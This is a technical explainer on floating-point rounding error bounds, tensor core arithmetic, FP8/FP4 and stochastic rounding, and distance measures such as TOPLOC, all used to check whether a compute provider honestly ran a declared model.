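| Format for the running total | *nu* | Worst-case bound | Probabilistic bound, *λ* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0.00024 | 2.4 × 10^-4 | 1.5 × 10^-5 |
| FP16 | 2 | none | 0.13 |
| BF16 | 16 | none | 1.9 |

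In FP32, the probabilistic bound is 16 times tighter than the worst-case bound. For two runs with *M* = 100, it would reduce the tolerance from 0.049 to 0.0031.

In BF16, *nu* exceeds 1 once a sum has more than 256 terms, and *γ*ₙ is no longer valid. Actual errors can also be large. Suppose a program adds 4,096 ones in BF16 from left to right. The total stops at 256, since 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. A program that adds in pairs gets exactly 4,096, since every partial sum is a power of two. Both programs round correctly at every step, but their results differ by 3,840. This is one reason matrix routines usually keep their running totals in FP32.

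The bounds usually hold far more often than their stated probabilities guarantee. Higham and Mary computed 5,000 dot products of random numbers between 0 and 1, and the error exceeded the bound with *λ* = 1 only once, by 2%. They also factorised more than a thousand matrices from real applications and solved equations with them, and the bound with *λ* = 2.26 held in every case.

### A million elements at once

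A verifier usually compares a whole tensor, so a small chance of failure per element adds up. At *λ* = 4, each element has up to a 0.067% chance of exceeding the bound, which allows an average of up to about 670 exceedances in an honest run of a million elements. If errors exceeded the bound that often, a rule that rejects a run for a single exceedance could reject almost every honest run.

To make the chance of any exceedance at most 0.1%, the verifier can require

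10^6 × 2exp(-*λ*²/2) ≤ 0.001,

which gives *λ* of about 6.5. The calculation adds up the chances for the separate elements, so it holds even if their errors are related. If the verifier's own run also has rounding errors, there are two million chances to exceed and *λ* rises to about 6.65. The cost is modest, because the chance of failure falls so quickly as *λ* grows. Going from 4 to 6.5 widens the tolerance by about 60%, and for 4,096 terms in FP32 it is still only a tenth of the worst-case bound. (How to correct for many comparisons in general is a matter for the section on accusations.)

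### When rounding errors don't cancel

Ordinary computer arithmetic gives the same rounding error every time for the same inputs, so the probabilistic bounds are only as reliable as the assumption that these errors behave like random ones. Ipsen and Zhou quote the numerical analyst Peter Henrici, who wrote in 1963 that finding out when errors behave this way would be "a fascinating if difficult problem". They also found that their simpler bound, which assumes independent errors, failed for long vectors of non-negative numbers.

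Higham and Mary give two cases in which the assumption fails. One is a very long sum of non-negative numbers. The total grows until the new terms are smaller than half the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers, and from then on each addition rounds back down to the same total. These errors all have the same sign, as with the 4,096 ones. When the inputs were random numbers between 0 and 1, this began after about a million terms in FP32 and about ten thousand in FP16.

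The other case is a sum of identical terms. Floating-point numbers are evenly spaced between one power of two and the next, so adding the same amount repeatedly produces the same rounding error each time until the total crosses the next power of two. The overall error then grows in proportion to *n*, and no fixed *λ* will cover it for every length. Padding or repeated tokens might produce data like this in a language model, so a verifier should be careful about applying a probabilistic bound there.

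Errors can also be much smaller than the √*n* bound. When Higham and Mary drew their numbers from between -1 and 1, the positive and negative terms kept the running total small, and the error relative to *M* didn't grow with *n*. Their follow-up, *Sharper Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis for Basic Linear Algebra Kernels*, proves tighter bounds for random data with a mean at or near zero. *Bias- and Variance-Aware Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2024) tightens the bounds by using the variance of the rounding errors as well as their mean. Each refinement gives a cheating prover less room to hide tampering, but requires the verifier to justify one more assumption.

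### Matrix units

The tensor cores that do most of the arithmetic in AI depart from the standard model of rounding error. They take low-precision inputs but keep each product exactly, which is possible because the product of two BF16 numbers has at most 16 significant bits and FP32 has room for 24. As in Cankaya's emulator, they then align a block of products and the running total to the largest number among them, drop the bits outside a fixed window and add the rest. Finally, they truncate the total to FP32, again without rounding to nearest.

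NVIDIA does not specify the order of addition or the rounding in its tensor cores, so researchers have had to infer them by testing the chips. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, ran specially chosen inputs on the chips, built a software model of each one, and compared it with the hardware on millions of random inputs. They corrected the model and retested it whenever the two disagreed. The table shows their findings for FP32 results.

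| Chip | Input format | Products per block | Binary places kept after the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | FP16 | 4 | 23 |
| A100, L40S | FP16, BF16 | 8 | 24 |
| H100, H200, B200 | FP16, BF16 | 16 | 25 |
| L40S | FP8 | 16 | 13 |
| H100, H200 | FP8 | 32 | 13 |
| B200 | FP8 | 32 | 25 |

The FP8 rows matter most for a verifier. Suppose an H100's native FP8 instruction adds one product equal to 1 and 31 products equal to 2^-14. The small products fall outside the 13 binary places the chip keeps, so it returns 1, while a B200 returns the correct 1.0019. The standard bound for 32 terms in FP32 allows an error of about 0.000002. A verifier that assumed FP32 output meant FP32 arithmetic would flag the honest H100 result as tampering, because its error is about a thousand times that limit.

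A computed sum can depend on which factors produced a product, even when the product's value is the same. On the V100, Khattak and Mikaitis added two products of 2^-23 to a product of 2.25. The chip counted the small terms when the 2.25 came from 1.5 × 1.5 but dropped them when it came from 1 × 2.25. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (Valpey, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal model of three generations of tensor cores and uses it to compare two published methods for improving accuracy on them. For certain inputs, the newer method was less accurate than the one it was meant to improve on.

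In 2020 Blanchard, Higham and colleagues, in *Mixed Precision Block Fused Multiply-Add*, derived error bounds for block additions of this kind. Their bounds depend on which precision the unit uses for the running total. To first order, as multiples of *M*, they are:

- *nu*₁₆ for 16-bit inputs and a 16-bit running total
- *nu*₃₂ for 16-bit inputs and an FP32 running total
- 2*u*₁₆ + *nu*₃₂ if the program first converts FP32 inputs to 16 bits

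Here *u*₁₆ and *u*₃₂ are the unit roundoffs of the two formats. With FP16 inputs and 4,096 terms, the last bound is 0.0012, mostly from converting the inputs to FP16. But two honest parties that start from the same FP32 numbers convert them in the same way, so the conversion error cancels when they compare results. The verifier therefore needs only the *nu*₃₂ part for each run. When Blanchard and colleagues tested a V100 with FP32 running totals, the errors were about a hundredth of the bound.

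These formulas assume that each addition follows the standard model, so the error on a chip that truncates extra digits can exceed their bounds. Based on Khattak and Mikaitis's figures for the A100, each block of eight products can lose up to about 11 × 2^-24 of *M*. A sum of 4,096 terms has 512 blocks, so the error can reach about 3.4 × 10^-4 of *M*, compared with 2.4 × 10^-4 from the formula. A guaranteed bound therefore has to use the block size and window of the actual chip. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Mixed-Precision Arithmetic* (2024) partly accounts for this by giving the block operation its own unit roundoff.

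Cutting digits off also undermines the probabilistic bounds, because it always moves a number towards zero. When most terms have the same sign, so do most of the errors. Mary (2025), in *Multiword and multimodular algorithms for emulating high accuracy with low precision*, warns that tensor cores then reach the worst-case growth of *nu*₃₂ and the square-root rule no longer applies. Methods that worked well on random numbers between -1 and 1 did badly on numbers between 0 and 1. For tensor cores, the verifier should use the probabilistic bound only if the terms of the sum are balanced around zero, which it can check from the data.

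### Bounds through a whole network

So far both runs have started each operator with the same inputs. In a network that is true only of the first operator. After that, each run feeds its own slightly different results into the next step, and the bound has to cover the inherited error as well as the new one. If a layer multiplies its input *x* by a weight matrix *W*, and *E* is the bound on the error in *x*, the new bound is roughly

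*E*′ = |*W*|*E* + *γ*ₙ|*W*||*x*|,

where |*W*| is the matrix with every minus sign removed. The worst case allows every inherited error to have whatever sign does the most damage, so nothing cancels.

The worst-case bound grows quickly with depth. Suppose each output in a network layer depends on 4,096 inputs, every weight is randomly 1/64 or -1/64, and every input is about 1 in size. The terms mostly cancel, so the outputs are also about 1 in size. But the absolute weights in each row add up to 64, so the bound multiplies the inherited error by 64 at every layer. With FP32 arithmetic, the bound is about 0.016 after one layer, 1.02 after two (already as large as the activations), and 10^61 after 36.

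Honest errors don't grow as fast as the worst-case bound allows, because their signs are mostly unrelated to the signs of the weights, so they cancel. Even the CUDA change that Cankaya measured moved the hidden states by only a few percent. The bound is valid, but a tolerance set from it would accept any output. Real networks can also magnify errors in other ways, such as by dividing by a small number during normalisation.

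Checking one operator at a time prevents rounding errors from accumulating across operators. If the prover records an operator's inputs and outputs, the verifier can rerun that operator on the recorded inputs and check that the outputs agree within the bound for a single step. *TAO* (2025), a scheme for settling disputes about neural-network computations, derives both worst-case and probabilistic bounds of this kind.

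### Thresholds from the data

Engineers face a similar problem when they check for hardware faults. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in a chip and corrupt a matrix product without warning. A common defence, algorithm-based fault tolerance, tests the product *C* = *AB* with checksums. It adds up each row of *B* to get a column of totals, then multiplies *A* by that column. The result should equal the row totals of *C*. For example, if a row of *A* is (1, 2) and the rows of *B* are (3, 4) and (5, 6), the corresponding row of *C* is (13, 16), which adds up to 29. The rows of *B* add up to 7 and 11, and 1 × 7 + 2 × 11 is also 29. If a fault turns the 16 into 20, the row of *C* adds up to 33 and the test fails.

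A second checksum, which weights each column by its position, can be used to locate the fault. In the example, the plain total is off by 4 and the weighted total by 8, so the fault is in column 8/4 = 2, and the program can subtract 4 to correct it. Both tests take little compute because they multiply a matrix by one or two columns instead of by another full matrix.

The two ways of computing the total round differently, so the test needs a tolerance. Gao, Hua and Chen (2026), in *V-ABFT*, report that worst-case thresholds are 10,000 to 100,000 times larger than the real errors and miss most of the faults a test could catch. They set the threshold from the mean and spread of the numbers in the matrices. For one row of *A*, with mean *μ*_A and standard deviation *σ*_A, it is

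*τ* = *e*_max × (*D* + 2.5*V* + 2.5*W*),

- *D* = *N*|*μ*_A| Σ|*μ*_k|
- *V* = √(*N* *μ*_A² Σ*σ*_k² + *N*² *σ*_A² Σ*μ*_k²)
- *W* = √*N* *σ*_A √(Σ*σ*_k²)

where *N* is the number of columns in *B*, and *μ*_k and *σ*_k are the mean and standard deviation of row *k* of *B*. *D* covers the part of the error that comes from the averages, and *V* and *W* cover random variation around them. To save time, the program doesn't compute the variances exactly. It uses (max - mean)(mean - min), which is never smaller than the true variance.

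The factor *e*_max is the relative error of the checksum test, which Gao and colleagues measure instead of deriving. They run many trials on the chip being used, take the largest error and add 20%. On an H100 they recommend 0.008 for BF16 results, about twice the unit roundoff. The method therefore relies partly on calibration and has the same weakness on hardware that nobody has measured.

Gao and colleagues saw no false alarms in 100,000 trials of each configuration, or in several thousand matrix products from real models. At 95% confidence, 100,000 trials without a false alarm put the true rate at no more than about 3 in 100,000. The thresholds were 7 to 20 times the actual errors in FP32 and 48 to 158 times in BF16.

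To measure how often the test caught faults, they flipped single bits in the exponents of BF16 numbers. Each flip multiplies or divides a number by a power of two. The table shows the share of faults caught when *A* was 128 by 1,024 and *B* was 1,024 by 256.

| Factor by which the fault changes one number | Normal data, mean near 0 | Normal data, mean 1 | Uniform data, -1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
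| 2 | 0.01% | 0% | 19.66% |
| 4 | 36.70% | 69.55% | 46.85% |
| 16 | 73.48% | 100% | 75.03% |
| 256 | 99.99% | not reported | 99.86% |
| 65,536 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The threshold formula explains the first column of results. For normal data with mean zero and standard deviation 1, it gives a threshold of about 10 with the true variances and roughly 90 with the estimates that take less computation. A typical entry of *C* is about 32, so doubling it changes the row total by less than the threshold of 90, and the test misses the fault. The test is even weaker for larger matrices. With all dimensions at 4,096 and the same kind of data, it detected none of the faults that changed a number by a factor of 16.

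This is a reasonable compromise for engineers, since a trained model can usually tolerate small errors and the faults that ruin a training run are huge. A verifier can't rely on this argument, because a cheating prover chooses its changes. Adding 5 to one entry of a row and subtracting 5 from another leaves the plain checksum unchanged. Changing three neighbouring entries by 1, -2 and 1 leaves the position-weighted checksum unchanged too. The verifier can make such cancellations much harder by choosing random column weights after the prover hands over *C*, but small changes would still fall below the threshold.

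Gao and colleagues found that testing the FP32 total before the chip rounds it to 16 bits allows thresholds about 1,000 times finer than testing it afterward. A verifier that receives only the stored BF16 activations can't use these finer thresholds.

### Exceeding a bound and staying inside it

No honest run can exceed a sound bound, so a run that does must have violated at least one of the assumptions behind it. The prover may have used different weights or a lower-precision number format. The two parties may have started from different inputs, the chip may keep fewer digits than the verifier assumed, or a hardware fault may have corrupted either party's result. The verifier can settle some of these questions by recomputing the disputed entry in 64-bit arithmetic, where the rounding error is negligible by comparison. This shows whose number is wrong and halves the tolerance, because only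 the prover's rounding error remains, but it can't show whether the prover meant to cheat.

Exceeding a probabilistic bound is weaker evidence of tampering than exceeding a worst-case bound, even when *λ* is large. The stated probability holds only if the rounding errors have mean zero, which may not be true on tensor cores. When a result exceeds the bound, the verifier should check for one-sided or repetitive data before relying on the 0.1% figure.

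A result inside the bound may still be dishonest. In the invented network, suppose the prover uses compressed weights, each changed by about 1%, up or down at random. This shifts a typical output by about 0.01. If both parties add in FP32, the worst-case tolerance for a single layer is 0.031, so the change usually passes. The probabilistic tolerance with *λ* = 6.65 is about 0.003, which the change would exceed in most elements. But if the parties store their outputs in BF16, rounding an output of about 1 can add nearly 0.004 to each side's error, and the probabilistic tolerance rises to about 0.011. The change then passes in most elements, although the pattern of small differences across the whole tensor could still reveal the substitution.

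## Low-precision formats and stochastic rounding

In the last example, storing outputs in BF16 instead of FP32 hid most of a 1% change to the weights. Developers now use formats with far fewer digits than BF16, because they take less memory and let a chip do more arithmetic per second. Fewer digits make honest runs differ more, and some training methods also deliberately round numbers at random.

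### BF16, FP16 and FP32 compared

Suppose a program adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, where the numbers just above 1 lie 0.0078 apart. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and adding 1 then rounds the total up to 1.0078. If it starts with 1, each small number is lost to rounding and the total stays at 1. In FP32 both orders give the same result, about 1.0043.

This example comes from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), the 12-configuration study mentioned earlier under its other title. The study tested four language models on five sets of maths and programming problems, using every combination of chip type (L40S or A100), chip count (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). The models always chose the top-scoring token. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points, on AIME'24, a set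 of 30 competition maths problems.

| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so small differences in the table mean little. The second model even varied more in FP16 than in BF16. The first two models write long chains of reasoning, up to 32,768 tokens, so a rounding difference has more chances to change a word. The length of the first model's replies had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens in BF16 and zero in FP32. On a larger set of 500 maths problems, its replies diverged on more than 90% in BF16 and 2.2% in FP32.

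Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, ran five models on an A100, an H100 and AMD's MI300X and compared the final hidden states with those of an FP32 run. BF16's unit roundoff is eight times FP16's, so its mean squared error should be about 64 times as large, but the measured ratio was between 23 and 54. On 4,500 medical, legal and financial problems, 8% to 17% of the BF16 answers differed from the FP32 answers, compared with 4% to 6% of the FP16 answers. These figures measure differences from an FP32 reference, and two BF16 runs may be closer to each other than to that reference if they share part of the error.

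### Accumulation and storage

Zhu and colleagues conclude that results differ between chips because of rounding between kernels rather than arithmetic inside them. Most kernels they profiled do their internal arithmetic in FP32, and almost all the error appeared when a kernel rounded its result to 16 bits to store it for the next one.

Two runs that reach identical totals also store identical numbers, whatever their error against FP32. Slightly different totals lead to different stored numbers only if a rounding midpoint falls between them. If accumulation makes the totals differ by *d* and the storage format's numbers lie *g* apart, this happens with a probability of about *d*/*g*, and the stored numbers then differ by *g*. The average difference is therefore still *d*, but the average squared difference rises from *d*² to *dg*.

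With FP32 totals and BF16 storage, a difference of one FP32 step changes about one stored number in 65,000. FP8 can be much worse because some chips also add with less precision. An H100's native FP8 instruction keeps only 13 binary places, as described earlier. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on this generation of chips, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a workaround that moves the running total into FP32 after every 128 products. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) includes a request to chip makers for higher or adjustable precision.

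An H100 can add FP8 products in two ways. Khattak and Mikaitis found that, besides the native FP8 instruction, another instruction converts FP8 inputs to FP16 and uses the FP16 circuits, which keep 25 places. This second instruction would therefore keep the 31 small products that the native one lost in the earlier example. Specifying only "FP8 on an H100" permits either instruction.

Chen compared FP8 with INT8, an integer format that also uses eight bits per number. For each format, he gave the same inputs to two kernels and counted how many BF16 outputs differed.

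| | FP8 | INT8 |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that differ, sums of 512 terms | 8.2% | a few per million |
| Outputs that differ, sums of 32,768 terms | 52.7% | a few per million |
| Largest difference | grows with length | one BF16 step |

Both formats store values in 8 bits, so the contrast comes mainly from how the chip adds up the products. It adds INT8 products as 32-bit integers, and integer addition is exact in any order unless the total overflows. In Chen's models, sums of up to 132,104 terms can't overflow. The remaining INT8 differences come from multiplying the total by its scale factors and rounding it to BF16. Chen used different kinds of random inputs for the two formats and ran the INT8 test only once, on one consumer chip, but the gap is far too large for the test setup to explain.

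Even those rare INT8 differences changed every reply in the kernel swap described earlier. When Chen rounded the weights' scale factors to powers of two, all 24 replies he tested matched bit for bit. Multiplying a floating-point number by a power of two normally changes only its exponent, so it causes no rounding.

The label "FP32" can be misleading too. Cooper and colleagues point out that recent NVIDIA chips usually run FP32 matrix products in TF32, which rounds the inputs to 11 significant binary digits, the same precision as FP16. A program has to turn TF32 off separately in PyTorch and in kernels written with Triton, a language for GPU programming. The specification should therefore name the format of the inputs, the running total and the stored result.

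### Block-scaled formats

The 4-bit formats use the eight magnitudes listed earlier, from 0 to 6, with a scale factor for each block of numbers. In MXFP4, a block contains 32 numbers and its scale must be a power of two. NVIDIA's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and stores each block's scale in FP8, with a further FP32 scale for the whole tensor. To convert a block, the program divides the block's largest magnitude by 6 and rounds the result to a permitted scale. It then divides every number in the block by that scale and rounds each result to the nearest available magnitude.

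The largest value in an MXFP4 block sets the block's scale, so it affects how all the other values are rounded. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a report by NVIDIA, gives the case of a block whose largest value is just above 3. If the value is exactly 3, the scale is 3/6 = 0.5. If it is 3.016, the next number in BF16, the ideal scale is 0.503. NVIDIA rounds scales up to a power of two so that the largest value still fits, which makes the scale 1, so a 0.5% difference in one value doubles the scale of the block.

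With a scale of 0.5, the block can hold the magnitudes 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. With a scale of 1, it loses 0.25 and 0.75 and gains 4 and 6. An element of 0.7 therefore becomes 0.75 in one run and 0.5 in the other, and an element of 0.2 becomes 0.25 or 0. Elements above 0.875 are unaffected. If the other 31 elements follow a standard normal distribution, the original discrepancy of 0.016 in a single element changes about a third of them by 0.25 each.

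In MXFP4, a block's scale changes only once each time the block's largest value doubles. BF16 has 128 steps per doubling, so a one-step difference in the largest value changes the scale of about one block in 128. NVFP4's block scale has eight steps per doubling, so the same difference changes the scale of about one block in 16, but by only 7% to 12.5%. NVFP4 also has a scale for the whole tensor, which depends on the tensor's largest value. A one-step difference in that value slightly rescales every block and moves about one in 16 to a different FP8 scale.

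These are calculations, not measurements. NVIDIA's experiments compared training quality between formats, not honest runs on different hardware.

Some software sets the scale from the largest values in previous training steps instead of the current one, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. A verifier that starts from a checkpoint would then need that history as well as the weights, or its first few steps would use different scales from the original run. DeepSeek's method doesn't need the history because it computes each scale from the current values.

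### Stochastic rounding

Rounding to the nearest number can bias training in a low-precision format. If the available numbers are 0 and 0.5, a gradient of 0.1 (a gradient tells the program how to adjust a weight) becomes 0 every time, and the weight never moves. Stochastic rounding chooses between the two neighbours at random. For a value *x* between neighbours *a* and *a* + *g*, it rounds up with probability

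*p* = (*x* - *a*)/*g*

and down with probability 1 - *p*. The gradient of 0.1 becomes 0.5 in a fifth of cases and 0 in the rest, so it is still 0.1 on average.

NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model in NVFP4 on 10 trillion tokens, using stochastic rounding only for gradients. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* reports that this rounding was necessary for the model to converge, and that applying it to weights or activations made training diverge in tests on a smaller model. Because a model computes no gradients when it answers a prompt, stochastic rounding in recipes like this complicates checks of training but not checks of the model's answers.

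It can make honest runs differ even when their inputs are identical. Two runs that round *x* to the nearest number always agree. Two independent stochastic roundings disagree when one goes up and the other goes down, which happens with probability 2*p*(1 - *p*), and they then differ by *g*. The average difference is zero, so the variance is

Var = 2*p*(1 - *p*)*g*².

It is largest halfway between the neighbours, where it equals *g*²/2. If *p* is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the average is

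2(1/2 - 1/3)*g*² = *g*²/3.

So about a third of the rounded numbers differ, each by a full gap.

The gap between adjacent numbers is large in a 4-bit format. Suppose one entry of a weight's gradient is a sum over 4,096 tokens, where the numbers being rounded are evenly spread between -2 and 2 and each is multiplied by 1 or -1 at random. FP4 numbers in this range are 0.5 apart if the scale is 1. The sum's typical size is 64 × 2/√3, or about 74. Two honest runs typically differ by 64 × 0.5/√3, or about 18, which is a quarter of that size. A prover that skipped one token in 16 would change the sum by about the same amount.

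Developers often combine stochastic rounding with a random Hadamard transform, which mixes the numbers in a block so that no single one dominates. According to *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), this reduces the variance that stochastic rounding adds. The transform flips signs at random, so the verifier must reproduce those signs too. NVIDIA used one fixed set of random signs throughout training, which is easy to record.

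### Sharing the random seed

The prover can record the seed of its random number generator so that the verifier can make the same random choices. *On Stochastic Rounding with Few Random Bits* (2025) describes the usual rule, which draws a random number *r* between 0 and 1 and rounds up if *p* + *r* is at least 1. If both runs have the same *p* and the same *r*, they always round the same way, so the variance of the difference between them drops from *g*²/3 to zero.

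The runs must also use the same *r* for the same element, which a shared seed doesn't guarantee. Many generators produce random numbers in sequence, and a kernel that divides the matrix into different tiles, or a job spread over a different number of chips, may use them in a different order. Each element then gets an unrelated draw, and the full variance returns. A better method is to compute each random number from the seed, the training step and the element's position. *What is New in Stochastic Rounding* (El Arar, Fasi and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA patent for a similar method, in which each network layer has its own generator, seeded from the layer's position.

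Different chips can also use the same random numbers differently. AMD's MI300 uses 20 random bits to convert FP32 to FP8 E4M3, while NVIDIA's Blackwell chips use up to 16. El Arar and colleagues therefore say that identical random streams can't ensure identical results on the two chips. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) notes that using too few random bits can also bias the rounding.

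Two runs that share the same *r* can still round differently if their inputs differ. If an earlier rounding difference has changed the fraction from *p*₁ to *p*₂, the runs disagree whenever *r* falls between 1 - *p*₁ and 1 - *p*₂, which has probability |*p*₁ - *p*₂|. For example, inputs of 1.2 and 1.2078 differ by about one BF16 step. Between the FP4 neighbours 1 and 1.5, their fractions are 0.4 and 0.4156, so the results disagree 1.6% of the time, compared with 48% for independent draws. Nearest rounding also disagrees 1.6% of the time for inputs this far apart, averaged over all positions between the neighbours. Sharing the seed therefore makes stochastic rounding about as reproducible as nearest rounding.

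A change in the block's scale has a larger effect. In the MXFP4 example, an element of 0.7 rounds to 0.5 or 0.75 in one run (*p* = 0.8) and to 0.5 or 1 in the other (*p* = 0.4). With the same *r*, the two runs agree only if *r* is below 0.2.

Huawei has proposed using the last 14 bits of each FP32 number as the random bits for rounding it, instead of running a random number generator. Identical inputs then give identical results with no seed to record. But honest runs differ mostly in those last bits, so a discrepancy of a few thousand FP32 steps, well under one BF16 step, can greatly change the random number.

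Checking one operator at a time, as described earlier, avoids these inherited differences. The verifier should also require the prover to commit to the seed in advance. Otherwise, the prover could claim to have lost the seed and get the wide tolerance for independent draws, or try many seeds afterwards and keep the one that best hides a change.

### Telling a cheaper format from honest noise

A prover can save a lot of time and memory by secretly switching to a lower-precision format, as in the earlier example of the compressed model. NVIDIA says FP4 arithmetic is two to three times as fast as FP8 and uses about half the memory. Quality may hardly change, as the NVFP4 model scored 62.58% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 62.62% for a similar model trained in FP8.

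A format with fewer digits increases the discrepancy between honest runs and is also harder to distinguish from the next lower-precision format. The ratio of the two formats' unit roundoffs gives a rough idea of the gap between them.

| Declared format | Cheaper format | Ratio of unit roundoffs |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | BF16 | 65,536 |
| BF16 | FP8 E4M3 | 16 |
| FP8 E4M3 | FP4 | 4 |

A tolerance that allows several rounding steps in FP32 will still catch a switch to BF16. The same allowance in FP8 could cover much of the change to FP4. (TOPLOC's trouble with FP8 comes up in the section on distance measures.)

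The table probably makes the problem look worse than it is for inference. All honest providers load the same rounded weights, so weight rounding adds no discrepancy between their runs. Those runs differ only where their activations round differently, whereas substituting 4-bit weights changes every output. This fits Cankaya's finding that a change in the 4-bit compression method was clearly visible even when comparing runs on different chips.

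Comparing text is a poor way to detect a dishonest switch, because innocent changes can also alter many replies. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same models in BF16 and FP16 on the same chip, and 49% to 100% of the replies differed. In one test on a small model, about half of the differing replies diverged where BF16 gave the top two tokens exactly the same score. A provider saves no memory by switching between the two formats, and serving software may choose either by default.

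Du and colleagues removed some of these differences by recomputing the model's last layer in FP32 whenever the top two tokens were nearly tied. This raised the share of identical replies by 12 to 36 percentage points for the models where it worked. When they ran every linear layer in FP8, recomputing the last layer raised the share by only one point, because most of the discrepancy had already built up in earlier layers.

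A prover can reduce the honest discrepancy by computing at higher precision. Zhu and colleagues store attention data as 16-bit integers and split each input to a matrix product into two FP16 numbers, one of which holds the digits that rounding would lose. With this method, at most 0.1% of answers differed from the FP32 reference. For Qwen3-14B on an H100, the time per token rose from 42 to 92 milliseconds, compared with 547 for FP32. A prover that doesn't know which jobs the verifier will re-run would have to accept this slowdown on all of them.

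## Distance measures for activations

Re-running a single token through a language model can give the verifier thousands of pairs of activations to compare. The verifier has to reduce their differences to one or a few numbers before it can apply a tolerance. The distance measure it chooses affects which kinds of tampering exceed the tolerance.

### Norms and other general measures

Let *x* be the verifier's activations and *y* the prover's, each a list of *n* numbers. The absolute error of entry *i* is |*y*ᵢ - *x*ᵢ|. The relative error is the absolute error divided by |*x*ᵢ|. Several measures summarise the whole list:

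- The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute errors.
- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares.
- The maximum norm is the largest absolute error.
- Cosine distance is 1 - Σ*x*ᵢ*y*ᵢ/(‖*x*‖‖*y*‖), where ‖*x*‖ is the L2 norm of *x* itself. It depends only on the angle between the two lists.
- Distance in units in the last place (ULPs) counts the steps between *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ along the numbers that the format can represent.
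- The 99th percentile of the errors is the value that 99% of them don't exceed. The median is the 50th percentile.

Suppose the verifier's activations are (200, -150, 180, 130). For magnitudes between 128 and 256, BF16 can represent only whole numbers, so one ULP is 1. Run A returns (201, -151, 179, 131), where every entry is off by one ULP, as rounding could cause. Run B returns (200, -150, 180, 132), where three entries match exactly and the last is off by two ULPs.

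| Measure | Run A (spread out) | Run B (one entry) |
|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | 4 | 2 |
| L2 norm | 2 | 2 |
| Maximum norm | 1 | 2 |
| Median absolute error | 1 | 0 |
| Largest relative error | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Largest distance in ULPs | 1 | 2 |
| Cosine distance | 0.000014 | 0.000015 |

The L2 norm is the same for both runs, and cosine distance is almost the same. The maximum norm, the largest relative error and the ULP distance are about twice as large for run B. The L1 norm and the median are larger for run A.

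The contrast grows with the length of the list. In a hidden state of 4,096 entries, an error of 1 in every entry has the same L2 norm as an error of 64 in a single entry. Dividing the maximum norm by the L2 norm gives 1/64 for the spread-out error and 1 for the concentrated one, so a verifier that computes both norms can tell them apart.

The verifier can't detect every kind of fraud from the shape of the error. Compressed weights change nearly every activation, so the errors look like run A's but larger, and the verifier has to judge them by size. Changing a single weight causes a concentrated error at first, but later layers spread it to every entry, so the shape is most useful when the verifier checks the operator where the change happened.

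Each measure also fails to detect some changes a prover could make. The 99th percentile of 4,096 errors doesn't depend on the size of the 40 largest, so a prover could alter 40 entries by any amount. The next section covers checking several percentiles at once for each operator. Cosine distance doesn't change if the prover multiplies every activation by the same positive number. Scaling the example by 1.01 gives a cosine distance of zero and an L2 error of 3.3, which is larger than the L2 error of either run A or run B.

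### Why relative error explodes near zero

Suppose the fourth activation is the sum 131 + (-130) = 1. If an earlier rounding difference turns the 131 into 130, the sum becomes 0. The absolute error is still 1, no worse than in run A, but the relative error is 100%. The ULP distance is 16,256, because BF16 has that many steps between 0 and 1. If the verifier's result is 0, the relative error is undefined because it requires dividing by zero.

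When large terms in a dot product cancel, the result is small, but its error is still proportional to *M*, the sum of the terms' magnitudes in the earlier bound. Its relative error is therefore large. If a verifier sets its tolerance by the largest relative error, a few near-zero entries will determine the tolerance, which will be far too wide for all the others.

One remedy is the mixed test that programmers use for kernels, which accepts an entry if

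|*y*ᵢ - *x*ᵢ| ≤ *a* + *r*|*x*ᵢ|.

The constant *a* covers entries near zero, and *r* covers the rest. Another option is to divide the L2 norm of the error by the L2 norm of *x*. In the example, this ratio is about 0.6% for both runs, whether the verifier's fourth entry is 130 or 1. A third option is to compare only the large entries.

### How TOPLOC works

TOPLOC, the scheme that Ong and colleagues designed, compares only large entries. It uses the last hidden state, the activations from which the model computes its logits. For Llama 3.1 8B, that is 4,096 numbers per token. The check has five steps:

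1. While the model writes its reply, the prover keeps the 128 entries with the largest magnitudes, and their positions, for every 32 new tokens. It also keeps a set for the prompt.
2. The prover encodes each set as a polynomial and stores the coefficients.
3. The verifier runs the prompt and reply together in prefill and finds its own 128 largest entries.
4. It evaluates the prover's polynomial at the positions of those entries, which gives back the prover's values.
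5. It compares the exponents of each pair of values. If they match, it records the difference between the mantissas (the stored fraction bits, which in BF16 form a number from 0 to 127). If they don't, it counts an exponent mismatch and ignores the mantissas.

The verifier accepts the claim if the number of exponent mismatches, the mean mantissa difference and the median mantissa difference are all within their limits.

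The polynomial saves space because the prover doesn't have to store the positions. Suppose the prover needs to record the value 7 at position 3 and the value 11 at position 5. The line 1 + 2*x* passes through both points, so it stores only the coefficients 1 and 2. A verifier with the same two positions evaluates the line there and gets 7 and 11. If it evaluates the line at position 4 instead, it gets 9, which the prover never recorded.

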